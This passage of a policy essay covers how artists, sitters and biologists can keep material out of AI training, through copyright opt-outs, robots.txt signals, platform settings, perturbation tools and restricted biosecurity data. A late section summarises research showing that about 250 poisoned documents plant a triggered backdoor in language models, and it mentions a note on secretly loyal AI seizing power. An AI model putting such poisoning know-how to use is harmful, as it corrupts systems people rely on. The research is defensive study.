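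They also assume that the attacker can't get an unprotected copy of the encoder and decoder. That assumption fails in their own experiment, because the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 is public and an attacker could restore the model without any training by swapping those parts back in. The method can therefore only help with new models whose developers never release an unprotected version. Even then, an attacker can choose a different model, so the method, like Salman and colleagues' earlier proposal, depends on other developers' cooperation.

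### Cleaning each picture or altering the model once

An attacker who faces such a model can either remove the perturbation from each picture or alter the model once and then use protected pictures as they are. If cleaning a picture takes effort c and altering the model takes effort C, altering the model takes less effort when the attacker wants to process more than C/c pictures.

If cleaning a picture costs 2 cents and altering the model costs $10, both invented prices, the two methods cost the same at 500 pictures. If tamper resistance makes altering the model 20 times as expensive, that cost rises to $200 and the break-even point to 10,000 pictures. A man who wants one fake picture of a colleague will pay 2 cents in both cases, so tamper resistance doesn't stop him. It matters to someone who runs a website that makes fake nude pictures of thousands of people, though he may have enough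 customers to pay the $200. Cleaning also usually lowers the picture's quality a little each time.

The attack that Kang and colleagues tested takes very little computation. Their simple alignment took about 35 hours for 80 passes through 3,602 pictures on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, 20 passes through the 73 Monet paintings would take about 11 minutes. The tamper-resistant model withstood those 20 passes, so an attacker would need a longer or better attack and would probably spend most of his time finding one. He could then share the altered model, and other people would only have to download it.

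## Who decides what enters a training set

The surest way to keep a model from learning a picture or an article is to leave it out of the training data. Developers and dataset curators decide what to include, within limits set by copyright law, data protection law and website operators. A photographer can refuse permission to use her pictures, provided she does so in a form that courts accept and crawlers can detect. The person in a portrait usually can't refuse, because the photographer normally owns the copyright.

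### The European right to reserve works

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. As the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains, this permission does not cover works whose owners have expressly reserved them in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for material online. A developer with lawful access to a work therefore needs the owner's authorisation to mine it only if the owner has reserved it.

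Article 3 contains a second permission, for scientific research by universities, museums and similar bodies. Owners cannot reserve their works against it.

Neither rule does much to contain dangerous knowledge. Biologists who publish open-access articles often choose a licence that lets anyone reuse the text with credit. Copyright also protects their wording but not their findings, so a developer could learn from someone else's summary what a mutation does to a virus.

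The sitter has to rely on data protection law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, has drafted guidelines on scraping for generative AI. They tell developers to avoid sites that refuse scrapers through a robots.txt file, an ai.txt file or a CAPTCHA (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). They also suggest skipping websites for minors. The public could comment until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ. The advice on sites that refuse scrapers would help the sitter only if every site that shows her portrait refuses them, and she runs none of those sites.

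### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including technology to detect and respect reservations of rights, and to publish a summary of what they trained on. The copyright requirement applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, even if it trained the model elsewhere. Both requirements took effect in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

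In the summary, the developer must name its crawlers, the period of collection and all large public datasets it used. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each. Small companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A national newspaper will probably appear on the list, but the photographer's own website almost never will, and she couldn't learn from the summary whether her portrait came from another site. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer owners' questions about particular domains.

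A voluntary code of practice spells out the copyright duty. Signatories promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt and respect other protocols that standards bodies adopt or that the industries agree on with the Commission's help. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. The AI Office still supervises both companies under the Act, but it can't hold them to the code's copyright promises when it judges their policies.

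The industries have found it hard to agree on opt-out protocols for text and data mining (TDM). According to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026), the Commission gathered creators, technology companies and rights organisations on 2 June 2026 to discuss which protocols would work. Writing for a technology industry group, Wham argues in *Copyright & AI* (2026) that mandatory but ineffective opt-outs would make AI development harder and more expensive, and that the Commission should support international standards instead.

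The Commission has also studied a central registry of reservations. Most existing signals cover only a web address, so they don't protect a copy of the portrait on a fan page or a client's blog. A registry could store a digital fingerprint of the picture itself. Pinsent Masons reports that the study found fingerprinting could identify works even after people rename or reformat them. A developer would still have to check its collection against the registry, and an owner would have to register everything she had made.

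### When a refusal is machine-readable

Many owners have written their refusal in ordinary language, in a site's terms of use. European courts disagree about whether that is enough.

The leading case concerns a stock photograph by Robert Kneschke. LAION downloaded it in 2021 from a picture agency whose terms banned access by bots. LAION used a trained model to check whether the photograph matched its description, then kept the link and the description but not the picture. The first court decided the case in 2024 on the research exception, but suggested that the agency's written ban might count as machine-readable because language models can interpret ordinary text.

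The appeal court in Hamburg took a stricter view on 10 December 2025. It held that a program must be able to interpret the refusal well enough to leave the work out automatically, and that Kneschke had not shown that any program could do this in the second half of 2021. The court also accepted the research exception, finding it sufficient that the dataset served future knowledge (Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION*, 2025).

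Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) points out that the result of the Hamburg test depends on the technology available at the time of the download, so the same sentence reserving rights could fail for a download in 2021 and succeed for one in 2025. The analysis also contrasts two earlier rulings. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, while a Danish court held in 2025 that a scraping ban in a publicly accessible web policy could qualify.

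Developers object that a crawler can't stop to interpret the terms of every site it visits. They also object that it would sometimes misinterpret them, as LAION argued in Hamburg. These objections are weaker now that the companies doing the crawling sell models that can interpret contracts. But even a good model can't settle what an ambiguous term means. For example, "no automated access" may or may not cover a person who downloads pictures by hand for training. An owner who wants to be safe should use both a technical signal and a plain sentence that names text and data mining.

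Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether an exception justified it, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. A few days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court seemed ready to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. The German court's decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral would leave the meaning of "machine-readable" unsettled for considerably longer.

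### Whether training counts as mining

The right to reserve works matters most if training counts as text and data mining, because the reservation then determines whether a developer needs a licence. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether training counts. In a pending case, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, accuses Google of using its articles in the Gemini chatbot.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. Szpunar still discusses the questions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of his views on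 them are provisional. He considers that training involves copying protected works. *In Like Company v Google* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, interprets the opinion as placing that copying generally within the mining exception.

A Munich court had ruled differently in November 2025, in a case that the music rights organisation GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. It held that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not those made while training the model, according to headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). An appeal is pending. On this reasoning, a developer may need a licence for a work the model memorises even if the owner never reserved rights in it. GEMA won its second case against an AI provider in the same court in summer 2026. *AI Briefing August 2026* (ADVANT Beiten, 2026) notes that the court applied American as well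 as German copyright law.

Szpunar's main advice concerns models that have already been trained. He says that a chatbot that retrieves news articles in real time and reuses them in its answers may, in certain circumstances, infringe publishers' rights. A newspaper therefore has to control training and retrieval separately, because keeping its archive out of training does not stop a chatbot from fetching today's articles.

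### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no equivalent opt-out. A developer sued for copying can plead fair use, which courts assess by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Whether or not the owner has objected, the developer needs permission only if the training isn't fair use.

In 2025, three federal trial judges ruled differently on whether training on copyrighted work without permission is fair use, and none of their rulings binds other judges. In Delaware, Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing, non-generative search tool. In California, William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of millions of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled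 for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown harm to their market. He added that training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with competing books.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. May (2026), in *What does the biggest AI copyright payout in history actually change*, finds the terms less reassuring than the sum. The settlement compensates authors for piracy, covers only past conduct, and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not the models. It gives developers a good reason to buy the books they train on, but gives authors no way to refuse that use. Our photographer would find it hard to argue piracy, because she put her portrait on the open web herself. As of August 2026, scraping public material for training was still not clearly illegal in the United States, according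 to *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026).

### Britain and California

Britain's copyright exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, but that limit can be hard for owners to enforce. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion but dropped its main claim about training during the trial, because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected the claim that the model itself was an infringing copy, because its weights do not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about its trade marks, and later got permission to appeal the ruling on the weights. The Munich court ruled differently, but its case involved lyrics that the model could reproduce, and it applied a different statute.

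In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Artists protested, and the government stopped describing it as the preferred option. Its position in November 2026, which committed it to very little, was that it had consulted both industries widely and would not pursue a plan that was bad for them, according to 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026), which retells CNN's reporting.

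Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative systems available to Californians to publish a general description of their training data, but not to get permission to use it. The description must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI challenged the law in court just before it took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. Like the EU's summary, the description covers datasets and not individual works, but a photographer could learn from it that a developer used LAION and then search LAION for her own pictures.

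### Robots.txt and its successors

Most technical refusals start with robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. Each entry names a crawler and the pages it should not visit. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, for example, the operator writes one line naming GPTBot and another disallowing the whole site. The format dates from 1994, and its designers had search engines in mind. An operator has to know the name of every crawler they want to refuse, and add new ones as companies launch them. If a company uses one crawler for both search and training, refusing it can also remove the site from search results.

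In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a single signal that sites can use to refuse training by all four. Anthropic's Kevin Kelley wrote the proposal (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The signal governs how the companies use a site's content, not whether their bots can reach it (TechRadar, *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*). A site can therefore refuse training and stay visible in search.

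The four companies will not apply the opt-out token in the same way. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that they have promised different starting dates. Google will also use the token to keep a site out of the pages Gemini uses when answering, which makes it an inference-time protection as well. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as refusals, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Site operators who rely on those tags and miss the announcement will lose the protection without noticing.

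The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working on a broader vocabulary since early 2025. By December of that year, its draft defined only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and participants were not close to agreeing on either. The process has legal weight because signatories of the EU's code have promised to follow workable new versions of robots.txt from the IETF. Other groups have released their own vocabularies, and Open Future describes several of them.

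| Signal | Origin | What an owner can express |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | Web developers in 1994, now an IETF standard | Which crawlers should avoid which pages |
| Content signals | Cloudflare, a network company | Separate choices for training, for use in AI answers and for search |
| Really Simple Licensing | Mainly US publishers and network companies | The same choices in more detail, with a licence and a price |
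| TDM Reservation Protocol | A project aimed at EU law | A reservation under Article 4 |

With so many vocabularies, a developer can plausibly claim to have missed a refusal, and an owner can't be sure which vocabulary the developer checks for. The four companies' signal may end the confusion, on terms the companies wrote, simply because their crawlers are the ones most operators worry about.

### Requests, blocks and the scraping of Cara

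These signals are only requests, but a site can also block a crawler by refusing to send it the file. The site's own server can do this, though most small sites leave it to a company such as Cloudflare, which sits between a website and its visitors. Cloudflare checks each visitor's address, declared name and behaviour, and returns an error message to those it identifies as unwanted crawlers. In 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page.

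The distinction between asking crawlers to stay out and blocking them also has legal consequences. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that OpenAI had bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring the publisher Ziff Davis's robots.txt file, reasoning that the file, like a sign, asks crawlers to stay out but doesn't block them. Under Singapore's July 2026 guidance, developers may scrape publicly available personal data without consent, but should assess carefully whether data behind a paywall or registration page counts as publicly available.

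Cara, a social network for artists with 1.5 million registered users, puts "NoAI" tags on its pages to ask scrapers not to use the images. In August 2026, Nanda reports, someone nicknamed Heft took more than 12 million images anyway, and the traffic cost Cara's founder, the photographer Zhang Jingna, a few thousand dollars. Heft had considered the images fair game, but he apologised and took the collection down after seeing how upset the artists were. A second person, who had never scraped a site before, then used generative AI tools to scrape Cara again and published the images on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. A third scraper followed before the end of the month.

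The tags might have stopped a large company worried about its reputation and legal risk. They did not stop individuals who were hard to sue, and coding tools now let such people scrape sites with less skill than it used to take. Stricter blocking would have slowed the scraping. If a site sends each address at most one picture a second, downloading 12 million takes 139 days, but with 100 rented addresses it takes about 33 hours. Such a limit therefore stops casual scrapers but only delays determined ones. A login page is a stronger barrier, but it hides the work from clients and search engines, and most artists post in order to be found. Once someone has ignored the tags and got past any blocks, a protective perturbation is the only measure still attached to the picture.

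Blocking developers' crawlers can also shut out researchers, archivists and new search engines, because they use crawlers too and a network company can't always tell theirs from a developer's. Open Future warns that these blocking systems could create a layer of intermediaries and make it normal to pay for access to the open web.

### Platforms choose for their users

A photographer can write a robots.txt file for her own website but not for Instagram, because only the operator of a domain controls the file. On a platform, she has only the choices the platform offers, and most people never change the default settings. If one artist in twenty changed the default on a platform with 100,000 portfolios, 5,000 portfolios would stay out of training if artists had to opt out, and 95,000 if they had to opt in.

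ArtStation, where a large share of professional video game artists keep their portfolios, has just moved from the first kind of setting to the second. Epic Games sold the site to KitBash in August 2026, and the new owners soon announced that protection against AI training would be the default. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, found that artists' reactions mostly ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late", since scrapers had been collecting from the site for years. The new default strengthens an artist's legal position in Europe, but it is still a request and, like Cara's tags, does not physically stop a scraper.

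Meta proposed commercial terms that would have required businesses to let it crawl the websites they link to their Facebook pages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Pauses Proposed Terms for Websites Linked to Facebook Pages* (2026). A photographer who refused every crawler on her own site could still have given Meta permission by advertising her studio on Facebook. Artists and media companies objected. Meta moved the starting date from 30 October to 20 November, then on 5 November delayed the terms indefinitely, as Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. But Meta's existing advertising terms already let it crawl advertisers' websites, including for training, according to Southern (2026) in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*.

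Some artists left anyway. Samantha Waldron, who co-founded a photography studio in Wisconsin, deleted its Facebook pages and removed most posts and all outside links from its Instagram account. Megan Wimberley, who runs an organisation for cowgirl artists in Oklahoma, called for a pause in posting and began deleting her Meta accounts. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) includes CNN's interviews with more than a dozen artists, which show real anger but not how many people have left. Artists who find customers on the platforms lose business by leaving. Publishers and artists protesting together got the terms postponed, which no individual could have done by changing a setting.

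### Copies made before the refusal

A reservation of rights applies only to copies made after it. If a photographer posted her portrait in 2019, a crawler copied it in 2021 and she reserves her rights today, the reservation does not make the 2021 copy unlawful. The Hamburg court's approach of judging a reservation by the technology at the time of the download is consistent with this, and does not help owners who reserved their rights after the download.

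The artist's remaining influence depends on whether the dataset stores links to her work or copies of it. Because LAION distributes only links, each developer who uses it makes a new copy of the picture and needs its own legal basis for doing so. The research exception that covers LAION doesn't automatically cover a company. The usual downloading program, img2dataset, skips pictures whose server sends a "noai" instruction, unless the user turns that check off. The copycat's collection from Cara contains the images themselves, so later changes to the site by Cara or its artists won't affect it.

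In such cases the host of the dataset has the most power. Hugging Face can remove a collection, but the one from Cara was still online on 25 August 2026 despite many requests. Removal would stop new downloads but would not affect existing copies. Zhang and Heft are building a tool called Lantern to help artists find out whether someone has scraped their work and where the copies are. Artists could use this evidence in a takedown request or a lawsuit, which is about the most they can hope for once a collection has spread.

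Developers can also get training data from web archives. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has stored copies of billions of web pages since 2008, and LAION took the links in its datasets from those copies. A site owner can block Common Crawl's crawler in a robots.txt file, but this only prevents future copies and does not remove the old ones. Some news publishers have begun to restrict the Internet Archive too, because developers could collect articles from it instead of from the newspapers' own sites, and historians lose a record of the news as a result.

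Finished models are hard to change. Stability AI agreed to leave works out of Stable Diffusion 3 if their owners opted out, and by March 2023 the opt-outs covered about 80 million pictures. The opt-outs had no effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had already downloaded and continued to use. To honour a late refusal fully, a developer would have to retrain the model, and no law discussed here clearly requires that for a single portrait.

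### Access to hazardous biological data

Owners of data that contains dangerous knowledge often want to share it, while other people object because they worry about what a model could do with it. A developer's filter applies only to that developer's models, and attackers who have the missing data can easily undo the filter's effect by fine-tuning on it. Restricting access at the source would apply to every developer and make the data harder for attackers to get.

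In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed a scale of "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all biological data would stay open, but stricter levels would apply to the small amount that could teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous, such as measurements of how particular mutations affect its spread. Scientists would have to identify themselves to use that data, and at the top levels they would work with it inside a secure computer system instead of downloading it. Researchers must already apply for access to many collections of human genomes, though the purpose there is to protect patients' privacy.

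The case for open science is also strong. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and vaccine designers started work within days without asking anyone's permission. Having to apply for access to such data would slow this work, and would probably be hardest on scientists in poorer countries, who have fewer connections to the institutions that decide. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Maiwald and colleagues needed public data on viral proteins to show how easily filtering is undone.

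These arguments are stronger for some kinds of data than for others. A genome from a new outbreak is urgently useful to thousands of laboratories and is little help by itself in making the virus more dangerous. A large table of mutations and their effects on infectiousness is useful to far fewer people and is close to ideal training data. Publishing the genomes but restricting the tables would keep most of the benefit of openness, although vaccine designers need some of the tables and would have to apply for access.

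Timing limits this approach as much as it limits the photographer's. Nobody can recall the sequences and measurements already in public databases, so the rules would mainly cover experiments that scientists have yet to publish. The protection would also be incomplete, because models can regain part of a filtered ability from permitted data on other organisms. Little would change for our biologists. They could publish their article as before, with its conclusions and methods, and deposit the full table of measurements where other researchers have to ask for it. Crawlers would still copy the article, and a model trained on it could repeat its conclusions about the mutations it discusses, but the model would have much less to learn from about other mutations.

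## Who should carry the work of protection

A photographer who wants to protect her portrait can alter the image file, edit her robots.txt and change her settings on every platform she uses. The biologists can do almost nothing to their article without making it less useful to readers. Developers and operators can do much more in both cases, so many artists and some researchers think the main duty should fall on them. The illustrator Eva Toorenent told Communications of the ACM that it is unreasonable for artists to have to ask each company to leave their work out. She compared this to companies promising that "if you ask nicely, we won't break into your house".

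### The case for a duty on developers and operators

A company that trains and hosts a model controls most of the steps at which a protection can work, and it can revise its choices later. A photographer who wants to protect their images has to act before the company does and can't revise that protection afterward.

A company can also act once for everyone. If 10,000 illustrators each treated 20 pictures with Glaze on computers without a suitable graphics card, the work would take 400,000 hours of computing at two hours per picture, the lower figure that Januseva and Zarina reported. A developer could leave the same 200,000 pictures out of its dataset by checking it against a list of them.

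Individuals also apply protections without knowing whether they work. Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers, told Scientific American (*Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art*) that she runs each new picture through Nightshade and then Glaze. She has no way to find out whether this has stopped anyone. A developer, by contrast, can train a model with and without a protection and measure the difference, as Moonshot did with Kimi.

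The last and weakest part of the argument is that companies profit from other people's data and should therefore pay to prevent the resulting harm. Some developers give their models away, and people who never posted a picture benefit from those models. Profit is a good reason to make a company pay artists, but it doesn't show that the company is best able to prevent misuse.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the later steps. Its duties would therefore have to apply before release, when it can still filter the training data, test the model or decide not to publish the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights and sells access to the model becomes an operator, and could reasonably take on an operator's duties.

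Researchers who build protections mostly want the work to be shared. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* argues that today's tools put the burden mainly on users, and that developers should make their models support those tools. *VOID* (2026), which presents a new perturbation against imitation, recommends using it alongside consent rules, platform safeguards and legislation.

### What the duty would cost

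Filtering is cheap compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for their models in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $11,000 at the price Maiwald and colleagues paid for the same type of chip. The larger expense is expert labelling, which costs a small developer as much as a large one. Shared tools reduce this problem. O'Brien and colleagues published the code for their filter, and LAION's cleaned dataset spares other developers the work of matching hashes. Small developers could comply much more easily with a law that required them to use an existing filter than with one that required them to build their own.

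A duty could also make filters cruder. If a regulator fines a developer for every dangerous document its filter misses, and nobody can complain about the harmless documents it discards, the developer will discard too much. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err that way even without the threat of a fine. A fairer rule would count both kinds of error, but outsiders would then need to see what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues kept their removed documents private out of caution, so in practice an auditor would have to inspect such material in confidence.

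People who value open models worry more about concentrated power. If a handful of companies decide which parts of virology a model may learn, they also decide what students and vaccine designers can learn from it. O'Brien and colleagues list spreading power more widely among the benefits of open weights. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* adds that a technique that makes a protection hard to remove could also preserve a bias, a backdoor or a restriction that a user has good reason to remove.

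Developers already choose what to leave out whenever they filter their data. A legal duty to filter would at least give the public some say in those choices. Legislators could limit the duty to a short list of subjects and have an independent body review the list.

Finally, owners want different things. Some object to all training, while an illustrator may want to fine-tune a model on her own style to finish commissions faster. A law requiring developers to block the style of every living artist would stop her as well as forgers. Owners could instead make the decision and developers could carry it out. For sexual pictures of real people, refusal is the better default, because few of the people depicted would agree, and wrongly allowing a picture hurts them far more than wrongly refusing one hurts the user.

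### Publishing pictures that damage a model

Some owners don't want to wait for new duties, so they protect their pictures themselves. Glaze and unlearnable examples raise few ethical problems because they mainly spoil what a model learns from the owner's own pictures. Nightshade is harder to justify because it can make a model draw a cat for anyone who asks for a dog.

The owner can reply that she has done nothing to anyone's computer. She put a file treated with Nightshade on her own page, and it causes damage only if someone trains on it. If she has also refused training in machine-readable form, a developer that respects refusals will leave the file alone. But training without her permission can be lawful. European law lets universities mine works even when the owners have refused, and an American developer may have a valid fair-use defence. Nightshade would also damage models trained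 lawfully in these ways.

Her second argument is deterrence. Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's developers, told Scientific American that the tool could make training slower or more expensive, which might persuade companies to pay for licences instead of cleaning scraped pictures. This would work only if cleaning is expensive. LightShed detects Nightshade almost perfectly and can remove it, so a large company could probably clean the pictures cheaply.

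Altering data to prevent unauthorized training can also harm people who have permission to use it. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) imagine a company that publishes dashcam pictures altered so that outsiders can't train on them. An approved laboratory that didn't know about the alteration would end up with a useless model. They argue that anyone who poisons data must tell its intended users, and they propose using a hidden watermark to do this.

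The owner gives approved users a secret key ζ, with one number for each colour value in a picture x. The user's software multiplies each colour value by its number in the key and adds up the results, which gives ζᵀx. The mark raises this sum, so that with high probability

ζᵀx > ¾qε for a marked picture, and ζᵀx < ¼qε for an ordinary one

Here q is the number of colour values that carry the mark, and ε is the largest change to any of them, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a portrait with 3.1 million colour values and an ε of 8/255, the theorem requires about 37,000 marked values for the test to work with 98% probability if the owner adds the mark and the poison together. It requires about 343,000 if someone else adds the mark later. In the dashcam example, an approved laboratory can then remove the poison with software from the company.

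A key protects only the people who have it. A student who finds the poisoned pictures elsewhere gets no warning, whereas a public notice would warn everyone. A notice also makes the pictures easy to leave out of a training set, which is what an owner who objects to training wants. Someone who hides the poison and gives no notice probably wants to damage the model.

In their 2015 book *Obfuscation*, Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defend a similar tactic, in which people feed misleading signals to companies that collect data about them. They concede that this is a kind of lying, but think that a legitimate aim can justify it and that clean data may sometimes matter less than other values. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Neil Chilson replies that powerful people can use the same tactic to greater effect. He also asks whether it is ethical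 to do something that would make everyone worse off if everyone did it. This objection doesn't apply very well to Nightshade. If all artists used it, image models would get worse, but developers could avoid much of the problem by buying licences.

How much data poisoning harms users depends on what the model produces. Someone who asks an image model for a dog and gets a cat will notice at once, but someone who asks a language model about a drug and gets a false answer may believe it. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), by three researchers at Monash University, warns that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harm it is meant to resist. The risk that users will believe false answers is a good reason to judge poisoned text more severely than poisoned pictures.

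The same article suggests that data poisoning may be a form of civil disobedience, and quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that such disobedience can help stabilise a constitutional system. But Rawls had in mind people who break the law openly and accept the consequences. An artist who announces that her pictures contain poison comes close to this, but someone who spreads poisoned pictures anonymously does not.

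It is unclear whether an artist who poisons her pictures would be breaking the law. The Monash researchers say that American or British computer-misuse laws might apply, and that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. If she has never opened an account with the company, she has a good argument that its terms don't bind her. The American statute punishes people who knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. If the company's crawler fetches the picture from her website, she can say that she transmitted nothing to the company. Someone who uploads poisoned examples to a company's fine-tuning service would find that much harder to argue. Courts do not seem to have tested either case.

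Altering one's own photographs looks safe by comparison. The Australian Federal Police themselves worked with Monash University to develop Silverer, a tool that lets people alter their pictures to keep them out of deepfakes.

### Whether removing a perturbation breaks the law

Many countries prohibit breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. If a perturbation counts as a lock, removing it could be unlawful even where training on the work is lawful. Shan and colleagues raised this possibility in their response to IMPRESS. They thought using Glaze is probably both an explicit opt-out and a measure to control access, but left open whether American law protects it.

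Section 1201 of the American copyright statute forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. According to Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025), the measure must require information, a process or a treatment, applied with the owner's authority, before anyone can gain access. A password meets this requirement, but Glaze does not, because anyone can open, copy and train on a treated drawing without a key.

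A dispute about YouTube also suggests that Glaze may not count as an access control under Section 1201 of the DMCA. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* describes the argument that YouTube's measures don't control access, because anyone can watch the videos and the site only makes them hard to download. In 2017 a federal court in California interpreted the rule narrowly, excluding measures that permit access but restrict copying. Courts could still side with the owners of the videos, but the case for Glaze is weaker than the case for YouTube's measures because Glaze doesn't obstruct downloading.

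Another part of section 1201 protects measures that prevent or limit the exercise of a copyright owner's rights, such as copying. *Casebook Chapter Fifteen*, from Duke University's law school, reproduces its definition of circumvention, which includes "removing" a measure or "otherwise impairing" it, and a cleaning tool fits that definition well. The perturbation less clearly qualifies as a protected measure, because Glaze lets people copy the picture and only makes the resulting model imitate the artist's style badly, and copyright doesn't protect a style as such. This part of the law also targets people who make or supply circumvention tools, so it might apply to a program like LightShed, but it would hardly apply to a forger who types an instruction into a general-purpose editor.

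European law could be more favourable to artists. Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) protects "any effective technological measures" against people who circumvent them knowingly or with reasonable grounds to know. The directive's definition includes encryption, scrambling or another "transformation of the work", which fairly describes a perturbation. But the measure must also achieve its protective purpose, and a court might decide that a perturbation doesn't if enlarging the picture removes it. A service that cleans every upload to improve image quality could also say that it didn't know about the protection.

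Even if artists won this argument, the result might not be good policy. In *After CDSMD why copyright TPMs remain harmful to the knowledge ecosystem*, Erickson (2026) reports that legally protected locks have been compared to pollution, because their effects outlast their usefulness to the owner. A perturbation stays in the file after the copyright expires, and an archivist might then be unsure whether she could restore the picture. The law might also discourage researchers like Hönig and colleagues from testing protections, leaving artists to rely on the toolmakers' own results. The sitter, who rarely holds the copyright, would gain little either way.

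### Hostile contributors

People other than artists can also put altered material where crawlers will find it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much harmful text it takes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

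The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

This differs from Nightshade, which needs more altered pictures as the number of clean pictures of the same subject grows. The difference probably arises because ordinary text never contains the trigger, so clean documents do not counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Poisoning the open web may therefore work better for someone planting a backdoor than for an artist protesting against scraping.

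Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Earlier researchers had found such behaviours harder to plant. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters and into the training set. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, discusses the much worse possibility that someone could give advanced AI systems a secret loyalty and use them to seize power. The experiments by Souly and colleagues do not show that this would work.

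Anthropic thinks the defender has some advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the dataset and the trained model. The same order puts the photographer at a disadvantage, but here it helps the public, though only if developers carry out those inspections. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* notes that poisoned data often forces a company to retrain its model, so it makes sense to check the data before training. The law firm advises companies that buy AI systems to demand records of where the data came from.

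No individual could do this checking, so developers cannot pass the duty to guard against hostile poisoning on to data owners. Hostile poisoning also complicates the position of artists, because a security filter may detect Nightshade as well, and the altered pixels don't reveal why someone altered them. The developer can protect its model by either discarding suspicious pictures or cleaning them, but only discarding them respects the artist's refusal. *VOID* points out that widespread use of perturbations would make filtering more expensive and could cause false alarms, so honest developers would also bear some of the burden.

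### Which stage existing laws reach

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what happens after a developer assembles its data. The table shows the stage at which several American and British measures apply.

| Measure | Who it concerns | Stage |
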